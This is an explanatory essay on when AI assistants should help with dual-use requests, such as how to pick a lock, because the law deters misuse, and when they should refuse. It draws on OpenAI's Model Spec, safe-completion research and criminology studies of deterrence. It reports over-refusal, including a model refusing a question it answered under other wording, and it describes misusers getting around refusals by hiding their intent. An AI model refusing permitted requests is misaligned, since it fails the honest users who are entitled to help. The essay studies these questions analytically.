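# When an AI assistant should rely on legal deterrence instead of refusing

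## Refusal, deterrence and the question of relying on the law

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions from very large numbers of people. Their providers, the companies that offer them to the public or to other businesses, train them to refuse some requests. Most requests are plainly harmless and a few are plainly dangerous. In between are requests that most people make for good reasons but that a few people, called misusers here, would use to harm others. One argument for helping with these requests is that the misuse is already a crime, and police, courts and the threat of a lawsuit exist to deal with it, so an assistant need not refuse everybody. This argument relies partly on deterrence, which means preventing an act through the prospect of capture and punishment.

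Suppose someone asks an assistant how to pick a common door lock. The person may have lost a key, or may be a hobbyist, a crime novelist, a landlord wondering whether a cheap lock is good enough, or someone planning a burglary. All of them can type the same sentence, and the assistant often has little other information about them. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Eugene Volokh listed lock-picking instructions among the kinds of information that make crimes easier, and compared such information to guns, knives and alcohol. These dual-use goods have both harmful and lawful uses, and the distributor usually cannot know which use a particular customer intends.

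If the assistant explains, it may help a burglar, but if it declines, it fails the tenant, the hobbyist, the novelist and the landlord. Refusing a request it should have met is called over-refusal. The assistant cannot choose which error to risk for each person, because it treats identical words from different people in much the same way. In effect, it has one policy for everyone who sends the same words. If, hypothetically, 10,000 people ask and ten of them mean to break in, refusing fails 9,990 people to hinder ten. How much it hinders those ten depends on what they could find out elsewhere.

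### What the answer adds

Uplift is how much the assistant's answer raises the chance of harm above what it would be without the answer. If a would-be burglar has a 30% chance of getting into a house unaided and a 31% chance after reading the answer, the uplift is one percentage point, however alarming the answer looks.

*Victimization During Household Burglary* (Catalano, 2010) provides a baseline for lock-picking, using a US government survey of crime victims to estimate how burglars got into homes between 2003 and 2007. Of roughly 3.08 million completed burglaries a year, victims attributed about 63,600, or 2%, to a picked lock or window. In about a third, the burglar came through an open or unlocked door or window. Another 37% involved force, which includes breaking or tampering with a lock. The 2% may be somewhat low, since a householder cannot always tell that a lock was picked, but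 adding every case in which the burglar got through a locked door or window by unknown means raises the share only to about 4.5%.

These burglars had no AI assistant to teach them to pick locks, and a good explanation might tempt more of them to try. But a burglar who would otherwise have broken a window mostly gains a quieter way in, which is some uplift, though much less than enabling a burglary that would not otherwise have happened.

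People were arguing about whether to disclose security weaknesses long before computers. In January 1852 the locksmith Alfred Hobbs lectured at the Society of Arts in London and explained how to pick one lock design after another. When he reached the Bramah lock, the chairman asked the audience whether, as a matter of policy, Hobbs should explain the method. They said yes, according to The Spectator's report, *Society of Arts* (1852). Charles Tomlinson defended such openness in the *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853). "Rogues are very keen in their profession", he wrote, and they knew about lock-picking well before locksmiths discussed it. He argued that silence would therefore mainly keep honest owners ignorant of a weakness that thieves were likely to exploit first. He also expected open discussion to stimulate invention. He asked the lockmakers Bramah and Chubb what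 they had improved since the Great Exhibition of 1851 and printed their replies.

Tomlinson's case for openness barely involves the law. He argues mainly that openness gives criminals little they don't already have, and this argument would hold about as well in a town with no police. That is a large part of why locks make an easy example. Deterrence makes a real difference only when the answer gives a misuser something he would otherwise lack, and Tomlinson's main argument doesn't apply to those cases.

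### Refusing, and answering in part

Refusal means declining all of a request or the harmful part of it. For some years developers trained models to make a yes-or-no decision, largely by guessing at the user's intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this goes wrong in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI. They asked OpenAI's o3 model the same technical question about igniting a fireworks material in two wordings. o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise but refused the blunter one. At least one of those responses has to be a mistake, because the wording did not change how dangerous the information was.

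Yuan and colleagues propose safe completion as an alternative to refusal, in which the assistant gives the useful part of what the person asked for and leaves out the hazardous detail. For the lock, that might mean explaining how the pins inside hold the cylinder shut, why cheap locks give way easily, which features resist picking and when to call a locksmith, without giving step-by-step instructions for opening a particular model. Their test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which is close to asking about uplift. For example, an assistant asked about car thieves' most effective strategies gives a broad overview of commonly known methods. The law often handles dual-use goods in a similar way. Volokh notes that most rules for them restrict only certain forms of the product or certain ways of distributing it.

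Yuan and colleagues tested models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. Models trained for safe completion gave safer answers to dual-use requests than models trained to refuse, and were about as safe on openly malicious ones. A reasoning model graded the answers against OpenAI's content policy, so the study measured compliance with that policy rather than harm to people. OpenAI adopted safe completion as the refusal style in its published rules in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Other researchers are moving in the same direction, though some don't change which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, describes a method that aims to make refusals more explanatory and constructive.

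Safe completion reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because the tenant on the doorstep wants exactly the detail that a cautious answer omits. The argument for relying on the law concerns whether to supply that detail.

### Deterring, compensating and detecting

"The law will deal with it" can mean several things. Suppose an assistant gives a user a full explanation on Monday, and the user plans to use it to commit a crime at a neighbour's house on Friday.

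The thought of cameras, witnesses and a criminal record may keep the user at home, in which case the neighbour loses nothing. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of research from the US National Institute of Justice, defines deterrence as the crime-preventing effect of the threat of punishment, and treats it as a choice in which people weigh the benefits of a crime against its costs. So for deterrence to work, the user has to know about the threat before Friday and believe it. The research that NIJ summarises finds that certainty (how likely an offender is to be caught and punished) deters much more than severity (how heavy the punishment is), partly because criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes.

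If the user instead goes ahead with the burglary on Friday, the law has failed to prevent it. The police may arrest the user, a court may convict, and the neighbour may get some money back from the user or an insurer, but punishment and compensation come after the harm. Punishment can still benefit other people later. Prison may stop the same burglar from robbing the next house for a while, and the threat of punishment would soon stop deterring people if courts never punished anyone.

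Compensation also requires someone who can pay. A person who cannot pay for the harm he causes is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit only partly deters him. For example, Volokh argues that a small chance of owing damages will probably do little to stop a college student from copying crime-facilitating material onto a website. After the publishers of a manual for contract killers had to pay compensation, several people who were not worried about liability posted the book online for free, and it became easier to get.

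The provider also has system-level safeguards, which are measures it takes outside the model, such as monitoring, account bans and reports to the police. If the user comes back on Wednesday with questions about the neighbour's alarm, the provider may notice, close the account or alert someone, and the burglary may never happen. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, leaves some misuse to such measures, partly because the model often lacks the context to judge. But these measures can prevent the burglary only if the provider detects the plan in time. The user would still have Monday's explanation after a ban on Wednesday, and a discovery on Saturday would only provide evidence for the prosecution.

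The neighbour's door stays shut only if deterrence works or the provider detects the plan early enough. Compensation can still be a reason to help when money can make up for the loss, but that reason is separate from deterrence and needs different evidence.

American courts have tended to focus on punishing the wrongdoer. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a case about the disclosure of an illegally intercepted conversation, the Supreme Court reasoned that the normal way to deter unlawful conduct is to punish whoever engages in it, according to FindLaw's case summary. In 1982, a federal appeals court refused to block manuals that helped people use the serial numbers on the outside of certain locks to make keys for them. Volokh, who cites the 1982 case, is less comfortable with this approach. He argues that outlawing only the harmful uses of a dual-use product fails to stop many of them, because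 they happen out of sight and are hard to identify, punish and deter.

The two positions are compatible, because the Court was describing where responsibility normally falls and Volokh was describing how often legal deterrence works. An assistant's developer needs to know both, but the number of burglaries that follow from an answer depends on how often deterrence works.

### Whether the assistant itself must obey the law

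Whether an AI system has to follow the law in its own conduct is a separate debate, though it is easily confused with this one. When an assistant explains how a lock works, any crime that follows would be the user's. But if the assistant can operate household devices and opens the electronic lock on a neighbour's door at the user's request, the break-in would be the assistant's own act.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents, meaning systems that take actions on someone's behalf, should reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The proposal borrows from the law on human agents, who keep their own duty to obey the law when they act for someone else. Without that duty, an employer could profit by using an employee to push harm onto others.

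Legal rules made for people are sometimes awkward to apply to AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many legal rules depend on intent, a concept that does not transfer straightforwardly to an AI system. It also warns that conduct that is harmless when one person does it may do damage at the speed and scale of AI.

Explaining how locks work is often legal, so an assistant that never broke a law would still have to decide whether to answer a question about picking one. An answer can be legal and still be unwise. A locksmith who explains lock picking to one curious customer a week and an assistant that explains it to everyone who asks may both be acting legally, but the assistant will teach many more burglars.

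### The assumption and what it turns on

Relying on the law makes sense only if it deters enough would-be misusers, or if courts and insurers remedy enough of the harm the others do, to make helping a better policy than refusing. How much is enough depends on how much good the answer does, how much it would add to a misuser's ability to do harm, and how severe, reversible and traceable that harm would be.

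Severity here means how bad the harm is, not how heavy the punishment is. Deterrence always fails with some people, and the worse the harm, the fewer failures are acceptable. Even Volokh, who would protect most dual-use information that is widely published, would allow restrictions on speech that facilitates extraordinarily serious harms such as nuclear or biological attacks. He is tentative about these restrictions because he thinks they would almost certainly suppress some valuable speech too.

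Reversibility is how far someone can undo a harm or compensate for it afterwards. Burglary is less reversible than it looks. An insurer can replace a stolen television, but Catalano found that in about 7% of household burglaries someone in the home became the victim of a violent crime, and money does not undo that harm. Even the cost of the television is harder to recover if the burglar cannot pay damages.

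Traceability is how likely investigators are to trace a harm to the person who caused it. It directly affects the certainty of punishment, so a misuser who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear even a very heavy sentence. Traceability can also vary a good deal within a single kind of crime. In Catalano's figures, nobody was at home in 72% of burglaries. When someone was at home, the victims knew the offender in 65% of violent burglaries and 30% of nonviolent ones. In 46% of those nonviolent burglaries, they could not say who the offender was.

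## What developers' published rules leave to the law and to other safeguards

OpenAI's published rules on misuse depend mostly on the user's stated intent and on how dangerous the details of an answer would be, and very little on whether the law would deter a misuser.

In the first version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI used the law only to mark which requests were off limits. *Introducing the Model Spec* included a rule that the model should not promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. The example was a user who wanted tips for getting away with shoplifting, and the ideal response was a flat refusal. OpenAI added that legality is often complicated because it can depend on where the developer and the user are.

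A rule like that gives little guidance on how to answer someone who asks how to pick a lock, because explaining a lock is often legal and the assistant cannot tell whether a burglary will follow. The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025 covers the assistant's own compliance with local law in one clause and what users might do with its help in several others.

| Clause (October 2025) | When the assistant refuses | What other safeguards handle | Mention of the law |
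|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | The user reveals an illicit purpose | Spam, scams and other harms that depend on later use of the text | The assistant may explain that an act is illicit and what could follow |
| Hazardous information | The answer would need detailed, actionable steps, whatever the purpose | None mentioned | The assistant may point out legal implications when it gives a general overview of an illegal drug |
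| Best intentions | Only when another rule requires it | Action against the accounts of people who misuse an answer | No mention of police or courts |
| Transforming the user's own text | The assistant would have to add or correct dangerous detail | Blocking requests, monitoring unusual activity, responding to reports | The assistant assumes the user has the right to share the text |

All four clauses have "root" authority, the highest level in the Spec, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch them off.

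### Changes since October 2025

Two smaller updates followed, according to OpenAI's release notes. In December 2025, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the model should refuse to help these users conceal harm and should put prevention and early intervention first when there is a credible risk. The August 2026 update dealt mainly with teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises in questions and the limits of what models can do.

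OpenAI then rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The new text groups the guidance under five values, including harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as keeping within fixed safety limits and considering the "foreseeable consequences" of a model's actions. This could include considering whether the risk of arrest would deter a would-be burglar, but the phrase is too general to show that OpenAI had this in mind.

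Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI kept its red lines, the commitments that nobody should use its models for grave harms such as terrorism or creating biological weapons. The clauses in the table have therefore probably survived in substance, even if some of the wording has changed.

One change that Mowshowitz dislikes concerns the law. In 2025 OpenAI described its root rules as mostly prohibitions on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm, break laws or undermine the chain of command, which is the Spec's ranking of whose instructions prevail. The new description puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on violating applicable laws and exposing private information. The change is in an explanatory passage, and the lawbreaking it refers to seems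 to be the model's own. Still, it would be odd if OpenAI's practice shifted in the same way, since punishing someone afterwards helps least when the victim has been injured or killed.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. That matters for dual-use requests, which are rarely clear-cut.

### Refusing because of what the user says

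Two examples in the 2025 text differ by only a few words. In one, a user wants help building a spherical bomb and asks for its volume to buy enough explosive. The assistant should refuse. In the other, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of the same size but doesn't mention any plan to build it, and the assistant should do the calculation and add a short safety note.

OpenAI's rules require the assistant to refuse even the formula for the volume of a sphere to a user who has indicated that they want it for a bomb, though it would give other users the same formula. Withholding the formula prevents very little, since it is in any school geometry book. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping someone who has indicated an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse that purpose. OpenAI also counts it as a violation if the assistant declines to help with the bomb but supplies the formula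 anyway, in case the user only wanted help with geometry.

On this reasoning, it makes no difference how good the police are, because helping a bomber with his calculations would look like endorsement even if the police were certain to stop him in time.

Another good reason to refuse, which OpenAI does not give in this clause, is that what people say about their plans is evidence of what they intend. In the earlier hypothetical, ten of the 10,000 people who asked about a lock meant to break in, so the chance that any one of them was a burglar was 0.1%. If one of them mentions that he wants to get into a neighbour's house while the family is away, the chance is far higher, and any help the answer gives is much more likely to go to a burglar. Unlike the endorsement argument, this one leaves some room for deterrence, because a burglar who is likely to lose his nerve is less dangerous to help.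 But the assistant would need a lot of confidence in the police for deterrence to outweigh a stated plan.

A misuser can easily get around the rule by keeping quiet about his purpose. Suppose one of the ten burglars states his. Refusing him is worthwhile, since it doesn't affect the 9,990 people with good reasons. But the other nine still get their answer, and the one who was refused can start a new conversation and ask more discreetly. The October 2026 version might help a little, since Newsroom America reports that it has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions. An assistant with access to the first conversation would have grounds to be suspicious in the second.

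Under the 2025 text, the assistant should assume the best and usually comply when the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer. It may ask questions to do a task better, but it must never ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In the bomb example, asking whether the user plans to build one is a violation.

OpenAI does not explain this ban in the clause. A plausible reason is that burglars would lie, so the question would mostly inconvenience honest people. OpenAI does reason this way about political persuasion. The assistant should not tailor political arguments to a particular person, even when the user claims to be that person and asks for it, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

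### Withholding hazardous detail from everyone

If the assistant cannot rely on what people tell it about themselves, it has to look at what the answer contains. The clause on hazardous information takes this approach by ruling out detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit, could harm people or property, or could lead to large-scale harm, even when a historian or novelist asks. For example, the assistant may confirm that a certain virus is on the US government's list of controlled pathogens, but it may not explain how to grow a dangerous quantity of a listed pathogen.

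For dual-use information, the assistant should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions that could increase the risk of harm. This is close to safe completion and has the same drawback for the locked-out tenant. The presumption of good intentions favours giving him a full answer, but OpenAI applies it only outside its specific content limits, and instructions for opening a lock arguably fall within those limits. That depends on whether explaining how to open one common lock increases the risk of burglary, and Catalano's figures on how burglars get in suggest that it does so only slightly.

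The clause provides no scale for measuring this, and the same sentence covers both a cheap padlock and an explosive. The red lines identify the gravest harms, but for less serious ones the published text leaves much to the model's judgement, or to more detailed policies that OpenAI does not publish in full.

OpenAI's 2025 clause refers to the detail in an answer and the harm that could follow, but not to the chance of catching the offender. Legal deterrence would be most useful here if OpenAI were relying on it. A company that thought burglars were easier to deter than anonymous fraudsters could allow more detail about locks than about fraud, even if it considered the two harms equally bad.

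### Working on text the user already has

The assistant may translate, summarise or reformat text that the user supplies, even if it would not have written that text itself, as long as it does not fill in missing parts or correct dangerous details. This exception does not cover sexual content involving minors, which the assistant may never produce in any form.

OpenAI bases this permission on low uplift, since the user already has the content and many other tools can translate it or check its spelling. People also have many legitimate reasons to process unpleasant material, such as content moderation. Like Tomlinson's argument that rogues already knew how to pick locks, this argument does not depend on law enforcement.

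The argument that transforming a user's text adds little, because the user already has it, is less convincing for some transformations than for others. Someone who can't read a manual gains little from having it, so a translation may help them a good deal if they have no other translator. In one of the Spec's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, which the assistant should make. A scammer could copy the numbers out by hand, but the spreadsheet would save him an afternoon's work.

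OpenAI does not always treat the public availability of information as enough reason to provide it. Under its rules, the assistant should decline to find a private person's sensitive information even when it is somewhere online. This may be because searching for and collecting the information is the hard part, so the assistant's help could still make a significant difference.

OpenAI's general explanation of the exception also comes closer to relying on rules. It says the assistant should assume that users have the right to provide the text because OpenAI's terms of use forbid them to violate other people's rights. This reasoning has the same structure as helping with a dual-use request because burglary is illegal, and it has the same weakness. A prohibition is good evidence of how people behave only if they tend to respect it or somebody enforces it. OpenAI partly addresses this by mentioning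 system-level measures, such as blocking specific requests and watching for unusual activity, but it does not say how often they work.

### What OpenAI leaves to system-level safeguards

Under OpenAI's published rules, the assistant should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting. But if a user says they run a shop and asks which methods to look out for, it should list common ones without detailed instructions, even though a thief could use the same list. OpenAI admits that this "is not ideal" but argues that withholding all knowledge with a possible bad use would be impractical. It classifies the thief's behaviour as human misuse instead of AI misbehaviour, and the remedy it mentions is action against the user's account.

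Like the Supreme Court in *Bartnicki*, OpenAI places responsibility on the wrongdoer. It does not predict that shoplifters will be deterred, although it could have cited shops' staff and cameras to support that prediction. Its argument does not depend on whether shoplifters are caught.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit spam and scams, but the company considers them hard to prevent through the model's behaviour, because the harm depends on how someone uses the content afterwards. The same email asking a customer to settle an overdue invoice can be honest or fraudulent. OpenAI therefore addresses these violations mainly at the system level.

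According to the explanation of the exception for users' own text, the model will often lack the context to identify misuse. When a business sends requests through its own software, for example, the model cannot even determine whether there is a separate person at the other end, let alone what that person will do with the output. A monitoring system can compare many conversations and detect patterns across an account, but it lacks some of the same information, since the provider does not normally see the victim's inbox either.

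OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) makes a broader version of this point. It says an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's intent or full situation, what will happen to its answer, or what safeguards exist outside the model. OpenAI uses this to argue for specific rules. Even a model that could eventually work out the right response may do better with guidance that settles many judgement calls in advance, because similar requests will then get similar answers.

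The remark about safeguards creates a serious difficulty for an assistant that reasons about deterrence for itself. To conclude that the law will deter a burglar, it would need some idea of whether the police in his town investigate burglaries and whether he thinks they do. To rely on the provider's monitoring, it would need to know that someone is monitoring the conversation. The assistant usually lacks this information, but the people who write its rules can find out some of it, at least for broad kinds of request, and tell the assistant what to assume. They can also vary access according to who is asking. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), for example, records separate tiers for approved security defenders.

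The assistant also does nothing to make punishment more certain. Under the 2025 text it must not enforce laws or morality, which rules out reporting a user to the authorities on its own initiative. If a user says he wants to shoot someone, the example reply expresses concern and suggests talking to somebody he trusts. Only the company may refer a case to the police, when the danger is imminent and serious and a human has reviewed the case. Any fear of detection a misuser feels therefore has to come from the company's monitoring or from the ordinary police.

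### Penalties without a theory of deterrence

The closest thing to deterrence in these documents is the threat of losing an account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, state that users who break the rules or circumvent safeguards may lose access or face other penalties. This is a private sanction, and a fairly mild one for a serious criminal. The policies also state that OpenAI's rules do not replace legal requirements, professional duties or ethical obligations. This makes clear that the law still applies to users, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the law will stop them.

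The assistant may sometimes warn a user directly about legal consequences. In one of the 2025 examples, the recommended reply gives a serious warning of this kind to a user who is considering joining the terrorist group ISIS. If the user reconsiders because of the warning, that is deterrence in the ordinary sense. But OpenAI attaches such warnings to discouragement and refusal, and does not treat their expected effect as a reason to give a terrorist something useful.

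One of the Spec's stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. This goal may help explain why the assistant will not reproduce copyrighted song lyrics, even though money can compensate for copyright infringement much more easily than for an injury. The assistant's own output could be the infringement, and OpenAI has a reputation and assets to lose. Fear of a lawsuit can therefore make a provider more restrictive even where it would do little to restrain an individual user.

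The clauses on misuse allow help because an answer would add little to what a wrongdoer could already do, refusing would hurt honest people, and there are practical limits to what a model can detect. None of them cites the deterrent effect of the law. OpenAI may consider deterrence in policies it keeps private. It says that the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, and the 2025 text notes that some policies on hazardous information have to stay confidential because they contain such information. The company also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the public rules, and has released a set of tests, Model Spec Evals, to measure how far they fall short.

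Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, takes a different general approach. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, and thinks the 2026 rewrite has, if anything, widened the contrast. A company that relies on rules can study burglary once and write its conclusion into a rule about locks. The more a company relies on the model's character, the more often the model must itself judge whether the prospect of arrest is a good enough reason to answer, though it can see little of the user or the world outside the conversation.

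## How far the threat of being caught prevents crime

A developer who wants an assistant to rely on the threat of arrest needs to know how often that threat prevents crime. Economists and criminologists have tried to measure this since the 1960s, mostly by studying thieves, drunk drivers and people on probation. Many of these researchers start from a model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968.

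### The burglar's calculation

In *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted in 1974), Becker assumed that people offend when they expect to do better from the crime than from anything else they could do with their time and money. Criminals need not have unusual motives, only different benefits and costs. If a crime is worth Y to someone, the punishment would cost him f, and the probability of conviction is p, then the expected utility of the crime (its average value to him over both outcomes) is

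p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U measures how much he values each result. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, and who would otherwise gain nothing, he offends if Y is greater than p × f.

Suppose a burglar expects to take $1,000 worth of goods from a neighbour's house, and a conviction would cost him the equivalent of $15,000 in lost freedom and earnings. If the chance of conviction is 6%, the expected punishment is $900 and he breaks in. If the chance doubles to 12%, the expected punishment is $1,800 and he stays at home. Doubling the punishment to $30,000 instead has the same effect.

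Police are expensive, so heavier punishment for the few who get caught seems like a cheaper way to deter crime, at least for offenders who can pay the fine or who care about the extra years in prison. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, explain that this reasoning led Becker to conclude that the best policy was a low probability of punishment with long sentences. But Becker also noted that people with experience of the courts thought the probability of punishment mattered more than its severity. In his model, that would mean that offenders enjoy taking risks.

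For a burglar to be convicted, someone has to notice the burglary and report it, the police have to identify and arrest him, and a court has to find him guilty. If the chance of a report is 50%, and the chances of identification, arrest and conviction are 30%, 80% and 50% once the earlier steps have happened, the chance that a burglary leads to a conviction is 6%. These percentages are made up for illustration, since real clearance and prosecution rates differ widely between crimes.

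The criminologist Daniel Nagin points out in *Deterrence*, a 2017 review, that equal improvements in these steps need not deter crime equally. Someone who is arrested can lose friends, standing or a job even if no conviction follows. Suppose arrest alone costs the burglar $2,500 and conviction another $10,000. His expected punishment is again $900, with $300 from the 12% chance of arrest and $600 from the 6% chance of conviction. It would rise to $1,500 if courts convicted everyone the police arrested, or to $1,800 if the police instead identified twice as many burglars.

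An assistant's answer can change these numbers too. If learning to pick the lock lets the burglar in quietly, and this lowers his chance of being identified by the police from 30% to 20%, his expected punishment falls from $900 to $600. A developer who estimates deterrence from ordinary burglaries will then overestimate how much the law deters a burglar the assistant has helped.

### Longer sentences

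Simply comparing crime rates with imprisonment rates reveals little about deterrence, because crime affects how many people go to prison, and prison reduces crime not only by deterring people but also by keeping offenders off the street. Nagin identified five studies that he thinks avoid these problems.

The only randomised trial among these studies, by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, covered 198 people on probation in three New Jersey counties who owed court-ordered payments and seemed able to make them. Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reports that 39% of those who received a notice threatening jail eventually paid in full, compared with 13% of those who received the usual treatment. A third group received the notice along with community service and help finding work, and 34% of them paid in full.

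The threat clearly worked, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The court knew who owed the money and could easily see whether they had paid, so nobody had to detect an offence or find a culprit. Nagin also concludes from the trial that the consequence has to be unpleasant but need not be draconian.

Under California's 1994 "three strikes" law, someone with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for a third felony, even a minor one. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people tried for two such crimes but convicted of a lesser offense for one of them. Arrest rates were 17–20% lower among those with two strikes. The same comparison showed no such gap in Illinois and New York, which had no comparable law.

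Roodman recalculated the fall in crime at about 15%, for a sentence that he put at roughly four times the previous length. That is a modest effect for such a large increase in punishment, equivalent to about 1.2% less crime for a 10% longer sentence. His further reanalysis made him doubt even this effect. Roodman was working for a funder that supported reducing imprisonment, and he acknowledged that his conclusions might look biased, so he also set out the strongest opposing reading of the evidence. Even under that reading, longer sentences deter crime only mildly.

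In Richmond, Virginia, Project Exile sent felons caught with guns to federal court, where they faced much longer sentences than under state law. Gun homicides fell by 40% between 1997 and 1998, and supporters declared the programme a success. According to Nagin, *Prison Sentence Enhancements* (Raphael and Ludwig, 2003) compared adults with juveniles in Richmond, and Richmond with cities that had similar trends beforehand, and found no apparent deterrent effect.

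The other two studies used the birthday at which young offenders move from juvenile to adult courts. Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, used exact dates of birth and offence to follow people in Florida who had been arrested as juveniles. Punishment becomes much harsher at 18, but the police do not become suddenly better at catching offenders at that age. If harsher punishment deterred these offenders, their offending should have dropped abruptly when they turned 18. Lee and McCrary estimated a fall of about 2% in the log-odds of offending, and could statistically rule out a fall of 11% or more.

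Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young Americans to study how they respond to reaching the age of criminal majority. Young men who reached it raised their estimate of the chance of going to jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points on average, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. The survey relied on self-reported crimes, so it could have missed a small change. Still, the rise in their estimates makes it harder to argue that young men simply fail to notice the harsher penalties.

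Lee and McCrary think short time horizons explain their result. Suppose an offender cares half as much about each year in prison as about the year before it. A five-year sentence then feels 1.94 times as bad as a one-year sentence, and a ten-year sentence feels 2.00 times as bad. Doubling the sentence from five years to ten adds only about 3% to the punishment as he sees it, whereas doubling the chance of capture doubles the expected punishment. This explains why the chance of capture matters more than the length of the sentence, without assuming that criminals enjoy risk.

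Severe penalties can also backfire. In *Lethal effects of three strikes*, Marvell and Moody (2001) associated three-strikes laws with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. They suggested that a few criminals killed victims and witnesses to avoid a third conviction. The motive is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to believe, because it appeared in almost all of the 24 states with these laws, while figures cited by Roodman show that only Georgia came close to California in how many people it imprisoned under them.

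The best evidence in the other direction comes from a mass pardon in Italy in 2006, when the government released about 22,000 prisoners early. Anyone who committed another serious crime within five years risked having his unserved time added to the new sentence. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova found that each extra month of unserved time reduced a released prisoner's chance of returning to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, from a base of about 11.5%. Prisoners with more unserved time had also spent less time in prison, which may have affected their behaviour, but Roodman's best guess is that deterrence explains much of the result. Each prisoner faced a threat specific to him, which is very different from a legislature changing the penalty for a whole class of crime.

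### Police on the street

The evidence on policing is stronger. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. According to an account Nagin cites, street crimes such as robbery then rose sharply, while fraud was less affected. Klick and Tabarrok studied the area around the Mall in Washington, D.C., during terrorism alerts in 2002 and 2003. Police presence there seems to have risen by about half during high alerts, and crime fell. The alerts had nothing to do with local crime, so rising crime cannot have caused the increase in police.

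Extra patrols in the places with the most crime can also reduce it. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd randomly assigned some of these hot spots to receive about twice as much patrolling as others, and total crime calls fell by 6–13%. Braga later reviewed nine evaluations of hot-spot policing, seven of which found significant reductions in crime. Offenders did not appear to move to nearby areas in large numbers, and crime fell in some of those areas too.

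Nagin distinguishes two ways police might deter crime. They can catch people after a crime, or they can act as sentinels whose presence persuades someone not to start. He thinks the sentinel role accounts for most of the deterrence. Faster responses to calls have not led to more arrests, probably because most people call well after the offender has gone. He also doubts that better investigations raise the risk of capture much.

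He therefore refines the old rule that certainty matters more than severity. He argues that the certainty of being caught is what deters, because nearly all the good evidence concerns that risk and little of it concerns the chance of conviction or prison after an arrest. NIJ likewise reports no evidence that raising the likelihood of conviction or imprisonment increases deterrence, though this is weaker than a finding of no effect.

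Other reviewers mostly agree about the severity of punishment. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive lawful work, but far less evidence that it responds to harsher punishment. Criminologists at the University of Toronto wrote that they knew of no reputable criminologist who had studied the research closely and expected harsher sentences to deter crime.

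There is more disagreement about how far the effect of certainty can be separated from the effects of severity and speed. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) argues that most research overlooks how the three interact. Becker's multiplication illustrates part of this interaction, since a life sentence adds nothing if the chance of capture is zero, and certain capture adds little if nothing unpleasant follows. Weak results for severity may therefore partly reflect low certainty in the places studied.

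Making punishment swift and certain does not always reduce crime. Under HOPE, a Hawaiian probation programme, every failed drug test or missed appointment led to a short, immediate stay in jail. In a randomised trial, 21% of those assigned to HOPE were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of the control group. But when four mainland counties copied the programme, 40% were arrested, compared with 44% under ordinary probation, and a trial in Delaware also found little change. Roodman reports no agreement on why the results differed. The judge who created HOPE argued that it had always included treatment and support as well as sanctions.

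### Beliefs about the risk

The threat of being caught deters people only if they believe the risk is real, whether or not it is. When Britain introduced a legal alcohol limit for drivers in 1967, deaths and serious injuries on the roads dropped noticeably, especially on weekend nights, but most of the gain faded within a few years. The researcher H. Laurence Ross suggested that publicity had led drivers to overestimate the chance of a breath test, and that they gradually learned how low it was. In 1970 the police gave only one test for every two million vehicle miles.

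Nagin (1998), in *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, concluded that people who think punishment more certain or more severe are less likely to offend. But he also found that researchers knew almost nothing about how policy changes those beliefs. For instance, they did not know whether would-be offenders have a general impression of how effective the police are or a separate estimate for each crime. If the impression is general, seeing patrol cars might make someone more nervous about committing fraud from home, but if offenders judge each crime separately, the cars won't worry an experienced fraudster who knows how rarely anyone investigates fraud.

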